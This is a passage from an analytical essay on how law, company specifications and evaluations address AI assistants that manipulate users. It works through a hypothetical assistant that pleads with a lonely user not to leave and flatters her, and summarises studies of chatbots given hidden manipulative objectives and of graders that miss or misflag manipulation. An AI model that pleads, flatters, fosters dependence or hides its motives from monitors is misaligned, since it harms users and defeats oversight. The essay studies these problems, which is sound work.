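It's unclear whether Maya's assistant counts as a companion chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* quotes California's definition, which covers human-like systems that can meet a "user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant might fit that definition even if Maya uses it mostly for work. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, has a narrower definition. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, it covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up conversations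 about personal matters.

More states followed in 2026. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by an advocacy group that promotes its own model bill, listed 13 enacted laws in 11 states by 23 June 2026. It classifies most of them as protecting people, usually minors, from "extreme harms". It describes the other four differently:

- Washington's law protects minors from manipulative features.
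- Georgia's protects minors from some manipulative features.
- A second New York law, from 2026, bans companions for minors on social media platforms.
- One of Tennessee's two laws makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative.

Whether the Tennessee law covers unintended manipulation depends on its exact wording. A rule against training a chatbot *to be* manipulative could mean training it with that aim or training it in a way that has that result. On the first reading, the trained version of Reply C would be lawful, because the company wanted only satisfied users. A rule limited to training might also not cover the scripted version, since a company can insert a fixed sentence without training the model.

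### Washington's "manipulative engagement techniques"

Washington's *ESHB 2225*, in its engrossed form, has the most direct rule on the conduct in Reply C. It applies when an operator knows that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot to minors. The operator must then take "reasonable measures" against "manipulative engagement techniques", which the bill describes as techniques that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user".

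The bill then lists examples. One, according to the National Law Review's summary, is prompting a child to return to the companion. IAPP's *A view from DC* mentions two others: imitating a romantic partnership, and asking for gifts or purchases supposedly needed to keep the relationship going.

This definition depends on the method and its effect, and doesn't require intention. It also doesn't require significant harm, so it is much easier to apply than Article 5. However, the duty is to take reasonable measures, so a single plea to stay wouldn't prove a violation. If a chatbot still pleaded on occasion, its operator would have a good defence if it had tested the chatbot's goodbyes and trained it to stop pleading, but not if it had never checked for the problem.

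The definition is hard to apply because almost any caring reply could prolong an emotional relationship, including Reply A if a lonely teenager received it every evening. The word "manipulative" and the examples presumably narrow the rule, but a court would still have to decide what makes a technique manipulative, which the definition was supposed to settle. It may also have to decide whether keeping someone in one conversation for half an hour counts as prolonging a relationship.

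Adults have less protection. Washington requires notices for them too, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, but its rule on manipulation doesn't cover them. Public Citizen lists a Virginia bill that would curb emotional dependence among users of all ages, but the legislature has carried it over to 2027.

### Attributing an intention to someone

Laws that require intent need a way to deal with systems that act without detailed instructions. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts already have one, because legal intent has always been a tool for deciding which acts have legal effects, who is to blame and who should bear a risk, rather than a simple report of what went on in someone's mind.

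They begin with contracts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to take him seriously. US statutes also allow "electronic agents" to make contracts that no human reviews at the time. The intention needed for a contract comes from the decision to use the system for transactions. If Maya's assistant offered her a month's free subscription, the company might therefore have to honour the offer even if nobody there had thought of it.

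Criminal law is more demanding, but it also infers mental states from conduct and circumstances. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds of their own. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, distinguishes four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Pleading with a user isn't a crime, but a scripted plea would correspond to purpose. If the plea came from training instead, the company's culpability could rise from negligence to recklessness to knowledge as the company learned more.

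Gervais and Nay would treat some of an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. They reject the view that AI systems have no mental states and that lawyers must therefore always look for a human who intended the act. They also reject making AI systems legal persons, as the European Parliament suggested for advanced robots in 2017. Their approach resembles the functional intentions of Ward and colleagues, but it doesn't require discovering how the system works, because a court can attribute an intention on the grounds that doing so holds the right party responsible.

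That flexibility creates a problem, because if courts attribute an intention whenever they want to hold a company responsible, the intention no longer explains why the company is responsible. It may be more honest to drop intent where the law doesn't need it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay discuss, describe AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions. They note that the law can deal with such agents either by ascribing an intention or by holding people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

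Lawsuits over harm from chatbots increasingly take the second route. US courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so plaintiffs usually had to prove a specific human error. Gervais and Nay find that courts now also ask whether a company designed its chatbot to be safe in foreseeable use. Their main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case against the company behind Character.AI. A federal court in Florida issued an important early ruling in the case in 2025 but didn't decide whether the allegations were true. Under this approach, someone harmed by a chatbot's trained habit of pleading could argue that the design was defective, without showing that anybody wanted it to plead.

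### Reply C under each rule

The table applies the main rules to the plea that Maya receives.

| Rule | What it looks to | Scripted | Trained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Technique, effect and harm | Banned only if it substantially distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely | The same, on the Commission's reading | Probably not banned if the company took precautions |
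| Article 5(1)(b) | Vulnerability, effect and harm | Not banned, because loneliness isn't listed | Not banned | Not banned |
| Washington's rule for minors | Method, effect and reasonable measures | Doesn't cover Maya, but probably a violation if she were a minor | The same, unless the operator had taken reasonable measures | Probably no violation even if she were a minor |
| California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law | Disclosure and crisis protocols | No rule against the plea | No rule against the plea | No rule against the plea |

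These laws treat scripted and trained behavior nearly the same, so they mostly avoid the philosophical dispute about intention. Harm and the user's age matter more. Maya, an adult who loses an hour's sleep, has little protection under any of these rules, even if the company wrote the plea to keep her online.

Article 5 of the Act also applies to developers of open models. Someone who runs a freely licensed model at home for personal use has no duties as its user, but the European Commission says the prohibitions still apply to the provider. The provider could therefore be responsible for pleas it should have found before release, even if it never sees the conversations.

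EU consumer law may help Maya more than the AI Act does. It prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and it does not require significant harm. If Reply C appeared when Maya tried to cancel a paid subscription, she could complain that it unfairly pressured her. That complaint would be harder to make about a free conversation at 1 a.m. in which she loses only sleep.

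## What a specification for an assistant should say about manipulation

Because the law does so little for Maya, much depends on the rules the company writes for its assistant. A specification is a document that states how an AI system should behave, and developers use it to train the system and judge its replies. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its assistant, Claude, a constitution. Both companies tell their models not to manipulate people, but their rules draw on several accounts of what manipulation is.

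### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

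The passage that matters most for Maya, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations nobody anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If Maya asked for help with a bitter message to her ex, the assistant could ask whether she would still want to send it in the morning, but it couldn't secretly write a weak draft to discourage her from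 sending it.

Earlier versions dealt with manipulation more directly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a rule against steering users "with an agenda". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), told the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. It also told the assistant not to flatter people, and discouraged replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

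Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same "red lines". These are OpenAI's promises about how it will let anyone use its models, and one rules out using them as tools for targeted or large-scale manipulation. That rule covers a fraudster who runs a chatbot under a false name, but not a model that habitually pleads when nobody wanted it to, because then nobody is using the model as a tool.

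### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a failure of honesty. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It should take it as a warning sign if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. It may choose what to emphasise and phrase things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. One reason Anthropic gives for holding Claude to a high standard, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as these systems become more capable and influential.

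The constitution also says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to keep them talking for the sake of it, and that it should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It's fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on it for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to. Companies that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with threats or false urgency.

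Reply A fits all of this, although it doesn't mention other people. A suggestion to call a friend might sound like a brush-off in answer to a first message at 1 a.m., but it would be kind after three weeks of nightly conversations.

### The accounts behind the rules

Neither company adopts a single theory of manipulation. Their rules fit different accounts, which gives them wide coverage but also lets them conflict.

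| Rule | Source | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Don't steer users in pursuit of an agenda of your own | OpenAI, October 2025 version | Manipulation requires an intention |
| Appeal to emotions only when this is accurate and relevant | Askell and colleagues | Trickery |
| Don't exploit psychological weaknesses | Askell and colleagues | Exploitation of vulnerability |
| Be wary of influence you wouldn't want to disclose | Askell and colleagues | Hidden influence |
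| Don't follow instructions to use threats or false urgency against users | Askell and colleagues | Pressure |
| Don't optimise for immediate approval | OpenAI, October 2026 version | Indifference |

Suppose Maya says good night and the assistant answers, "You're leaving already?" The reply is neither false nor covert, so rules against trickery and hidden influence don't prohibit it. A grader applying the rule about weaknesses would have to decide whether politeness counts as a weakness. Only a rule about pressure clearly covers the reply, and Anthropic's most explicit rule about pressure concerns what other companies may tell Claude to do.

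### Why a ban on trying isn't enough

The most natural rule to write, "Do not try to manipulate users", restricts only what a system aims to do. It works for the scripted history, where the company's instruction gives the assistant an aim that conflicts with the rule. In the trained history, the assistant may have no aim to manipulate Maya, because training only made pleas more likely. It could therefore write Reply C and still comply with the rule.

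OpenAI's ban on pursuing an agenda has the same gap, and Anthropic's disclosure test has a similar one. The test works only if a model can recognise how it is influencing someone. If Claude examined why it wrote "Please don't go", it might conclude that it was being affectionate, and be comfortable telling Maya so. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models similarly justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about emotional connections with ChatGPT, attributes a model's behaviour partly to explicit design decisions and partly to how those decisions generalise, in both intended and unintended ways. A rule about aims covers only the behaviour that someone, or the model itself, intended.

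Rules against manipulative aims are still worth having because they cover tactics that nobody has listed, and because training a model to reject such aims might lead it to drop one it has. But a specification also needs rules that describe what the assistant must not write, whether or not it had such an aim.

### The rule that each account would give

The bypassing account doesn't give a usable rule, because its loose reading would forbid saying "I'm sorry" and its strict reading would allow almost everything. The other accounts give more usable rules, which the table applies to the trained history. For comparison, the table also applies the ban on trying to manipulate.

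| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't try to manipulate | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disclose how you are influencing the user | Allowed, with a needless explanation | Allowed, if explained | Allowed, if explained |
| Don't cause unsupported beliefs or unfitting feelings | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, because of the claim about loneliness |
| Don't press people who are leaving | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
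| Don't choose words only because they work | Partly forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

**Disclosure.** A general warning about sycophancy had little effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, but a more specific warning can work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labelled manipulative messages as they appeared, and explained each tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. People who saw these labels shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than people who saw none, and also judged the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

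In 12 interviews before the main experiment, people noticed short tags under the messages but hardly used a side panel that listed every tactic, because it overwhelmed them. Labels added little when the manipulation was already obvious, as it is in Reply C. Everyone in the main experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether labels would also make people distrust honest comfort.

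A specification can't produce this effect by telling the assistant to disclose its own influence, because an assistant that learned to plead through training can't identify the reason it does so. A separate program that monitors the conversation could at least identify the tactic.

**Don't cause unsupported beliefs or unfitting feelings.** This is the best rule for Reply B, and it still lets the assistant comfort Maya, because her grief fits her loss. It fails on pleas that contain no falsehood, such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. It could also make the assistant tiresome if taken too seriously. If Maya wrote that she felt like the worst person alive, the assistant might assess whether her guilt was proportionate. The rule should limit what the assistant adds to her feelings without requiring it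 to correct them.

**Don't press people who are leaving.** This rule is simple for a grader to apply because a goodbye is easy to recognise. But it doesn't cover Reply B, which has nothing to do with leaving, and it would forbid some good replies. If a user says good night after hinting that he might hurt himself, the assistant should ask him to stay long enough to find help. That plea serves his interests and is based on a real reason, so the rule needs an exception for danger.

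**An assistant shouldn't choose words only because they work.** Klenk's indifference view suggests this rule, which has the widest reach because it would catch tactics that no list mentions. Read literally, it also rules out the "I'm sorry" in Reply A. The constrained version of the view gives a better rule, that an assistant shouldn't write a sentence it would still write if the sentence were misleading or harmful. The assistant can apply this by imagining different facts. Suppose Maya's messages had described a partner who plainly loved her. If the assistant would still have written "Your ex never cared about you", the claim doesn't depend on her situation and shouldn't be in the reply.

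### A workable set of rules for replies

No single rule handles all three replies, but three of them together do. They could read:

- Comfort people by acknowledging what they have told you. Don't make claims about them or anyone else that the conversation doesn't support, even if they ask for them.
- When people say they are leaving, let them go. Don't plead, make them feel guilty or hint at what they will miss. If they may be in danger, tell them so and help them find support.
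- Before you reassure someone, consider whether you would say the same thing if the facts were different. If you would, leave it out unless it is an ordinary kindness such as "I'm sorry".

The first two rules don't mention the assistant's aims, so they apply equally to the scripted, trained and chance histories. Under the third, the assistant compares two possible replies, which a grader can also do.

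The specification should also say who can override each rule. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. If the rule about goodbyes were a default, the maker of a companion app could switch it off to lengthen sessions. It makes more sense to let only the user relax it. Someone writing a tragic love story with the assistant may want a character who begs her not to go, and she can ask for one. Even then, the assistant should drop the character when she really wants to leave.

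Difficult examples would also help. Mowshowitz complains that several rules already settle many of the new examples in the Model Spec, so they don't teach a model what to do when its principles conflict. "Should the assistant lie to keep a user online?" is that kind of example. In a more useful one, Maya would write, "Please just tell me he never cared. I need to hear it." Doing what she asks would break the rule about evidence. A good answer might be, "I can't know that, but I can see how much easier it would be if it were true."

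A specification may need further rules for teenage users. In its announcement of teen protections, OpenAI says its principles for users under 18 include encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help.

### Rules for the company

A rule about an assistant's replies can't control what training rewards. If the company scores the assistant on how long people stay, each round of training pushes it towards pleading with them not to leave, even though the specification discourages this. The company therefore also has to restrict what it rewards in training.

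OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment of this kind: not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The promise is valuable because it concerns what the company does, whatever the model's aims are. But someone has to decide which time is beneficial, and a company can easily persuade itself that Maya's extra half hour was beneficial. The promise also doesn't cover ratings, which helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025 even though nobody was trying to lengthen sessions.

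A more complete set of rules for the company would cover four things:

- **Rewards.** Don't reward the assistant for what users do after they have said goodbye. Don't let a user's immediate rating decide whether a judgment about her own relationship was good.
- **Records.** Keep a list of what each stage of training rewarded, including any older model whose replies the new one learned to imitate.
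- **Tests.** Say good night to every new version many times before release, and again after release. Compare the results with those of a version trained without rewards for approval.
- **Reasoning.** Don't train the model to stop mentioning its motives in its written reasoning, since this can hide the motive without removing it.

The records would let an outside auditor who finds pleas in the conversations check the explanatory condition, by seeing whether training rewarded staying.

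Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Anthropic says in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* that it will be open about the differences, for example in the reports it publishes with new models. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Measuring whether models comply

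Developers have begun to test models against their own standards. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces benchmarks for emotional reliance and reports on a ChatGPT update prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI defined which replies fell short, and someone with a different account of manipulation might count different ones.

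Outside researchers have built broader tests. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate users' questions and to grade how well assistants supported human agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulating users' values, so an overall score can hide a specific weakness.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for manipulation in four-turn conversations, running each model on 1,000 scenarios, 200 of them about emotional support. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of the same model then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics. Four models averaged more than 30 out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 was about as capable but scored lower, so capable models don't have to be manipulative.

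The assistants flattered users and encouraged dependence more in the emotional-support scenarios than in conversations about shopping or politics, where they relied more on fabricated facts and false authority. Emotional blackmail was rare across the study, but it had the strongest negative correlation of any tactic with how well the simulated user kept its independent judgment (−0.81). Encouraging dependence had the second strongest (−0.73).

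These scores don't describe what the models do by default, because in every scenario a hidden instruction set the assistant's main objective. The study is therefore closer to the scripted history than to the trained one. The fact that the simulated user gave in is also weak evidence about people, since GPT-4o may give in to things that Maya would ignore, or the reverse. Yue and colleagues had 14 people score 1,680 of the conversations by hand, which checks the automatic judge but not the simulated user.

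Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, asked whether a model that manipulates in one task also does so in others. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings, such as bargaining, selling a product and sorting someone's email. They varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how much manipulation would help it succeed. They scored the results with fixed rules rather than an AI judge. In the sales task, for example, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and a program compared each answer with the product's true specification.

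The models' rankings in one task barely predicted their rankings in another. The average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Debate and sales were negatively correlated (−0.54). With only six models, the correlation for any one pair of tasks is imprecise, but the average does not support the idea that each model has a general level of manipulativeness. A good score in sales is therefore a poor reason to trust an assistant with goodbyes, which have to be tested separately.

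Instructions also made more difference in some tasks than in others. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the instructions about manipulation influenced behaviour more than anything else. In the sales task, the quality of the product mattered over three times as much as the instructions, because honest answers about a defective product would lose the sale. So an instruction such as "do not manipulate" may have much less effect where honesty has a downside for the assistant. When Maya asks whether the break-up was her fault, the assistant may lose her approval by answering honestly.

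Zaman and colleagues define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision, a definition they take from *Evaluating language models for harmful manipulation*, a March 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues. They apply it to what models produce and make no claims about the models' intentions. The definition suits the trained history, since a model can meet it without having an aim, and it also suits Reply B. But it leaves out most pressure, because a reply like "You're leaving already?" distorts no information. A company that used only this definition could report excellent results for an assistant that pressured every user who tried to leave.

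### What an automatic grader can't see

Companies can't have people read every reply, so they increasingly use language models as graders. An example from Klenk shows why manipulation is hard to grade. A health assistant looks at what a user has bought and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On the hidden-influence account this probably isn't manipulation, because nothing is hidden. On the trickery account it depends on whether shame fits, which seems doubtful for a meal. On the indifference view it depends on why the system chose shame, which a grader given only the sentence can't determine. The grader can apply the other two accounts, but its answer will depend on which one its instructions assume.

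The opposite mistake is as serious. Klenk worries that a very broad definition, adopted for safety's sake, would burden designers with too many requirements. Automatic grading makes this worse, because most replies are innocent. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 supportive replies are manipulative, and that a grader catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- It correctly flags 90 manipulative replies.
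- It wrongly flags 1,998 innocent ones (2% of 99,900).

Only about 4% of the flagged replies are then manipulative. If the company uses the flags as penalties in training, nearly all of the penalties fall on replies that aren't manipulative. Many of these will be warm, since a warm reply resembles manipulation more than a purely factual one does. The assistant could become colder while still making some pleas in different words, much as the model in Williams and colleagues' booking task replaced one tactic with another.

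Graders do better when they compare replies than when they judge a single one. A tester can repeat the earlier comparison between two frightened users, only one of whom has been threatened, and ask the grader whether the assistant comforted them differently. The tester can also send a hundred goodbyes to two versions of the assistant and count how often each pleads with the user to stay. Neither test requires the grader to guess a motive from the words. In CogManip, the judge also looked for motives in the models' written reasoning, but this helps only if nobody has trained the models to leave such motives out of that reasoning.

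### Whether guidance differs from manipulation

All of this assumes that good influence differs from manipulation in some way that a rule could capture. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks people draw the line using a mistaken picture of free will. They see a decision as someone's own if they trace it to her will and no further, and as manipulated if they trace it to somebody else's. But every decision has earlier causes, including hormones, upbringing and the last thing a friend said. The better a system can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether her choice started with her. Byrnes adds that people choose between words like "counsel" and "manipulation" partly according to whether they approve of the influence.

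He then goes through the proposed definitions and finds a problem with each:

- **Compare what she wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.** True information also changes what people want, so this would count honest advice as manipulation.
- **Compare it with what she would conclude after ideal reflection.** Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know how to train a system to care about it. Tarsney's definition is of this kind.
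- **Require the AI not to care what she ends up wanting.** An AI that explains something difficult has to care whether the person understands it, and what people believe affects what they want.
- **Let the AI learn from people's judgments of good and bad influence.** A capable system could gradually shift those judgments.

Byrnes is looking for a definition that would hold up inside a future AI far more capable than people, with motives loosely modelled on those of the human brain. He says explicitly that he isn't commenting on language models. A specification for Maya's assistant can rely on simpler questions of fact and evidence, such as whether her messages support a claim about her ex, whether she has said good night, and whether the comfort the assistant offers changes when the danger does. Answering them doesn't require assuming that her will is free of earlier causes. Her tiredness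 causes her to go to bed and the plea causes her to stay up, but only the tiredness is also a reason for what she does.

His objection to the third proposal counts against a crude version of the indifference rule. A good teacher picks an example because it works, and an assistant forbidden to do so would explain things badly. The constrained version allows this choice, because the teacher would drop the example on learning that it was misleading.

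The objection to the fourth proposal is harder to dismiss, and it applies to today's assistants. Graders learn from human judgments, which can change. If companion apps made pleading normal, people might stop minding it, and a grader trained on their latest ratings would stop flagging it. This is a good reason to write down the rule about goodbyes and keep it, instead of letting each new model infer it from what users currently accept.

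### Whether written principles carry over to new situations

A specification can list goodbyes, but it can't list every situation where manipulation might occur. Maya may use voice, write in another language, or ask the assistant to play her ex. This is why Anthropic relies mainly on broad principles. In announcing its constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps some for high-stakes cases. But it argues that models can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw.

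The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas, though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

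That last result suggests that an assistant trained on a thousand polite goodbyes might learn to say goodbye nicely and still flatter Maya about her ex. But teaching principles isn't certain to work either. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

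The two statements are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues describe particular kinds of training that carried over, and Lindsey describes what often happens. Neither concerns emotional support, so a company would have to run its own tests. It could train one copy of its assistant on examples of good goodbyes, a second on the reasons for letting people leave, and a third on both. It could then test all three on situations the training didn't cover, such as a user who wants to cancel a subscription, a teenager who says he would rather see his friends tonight, or Maya mentioning, in the third month of nightly conversations, that she has met someone new.
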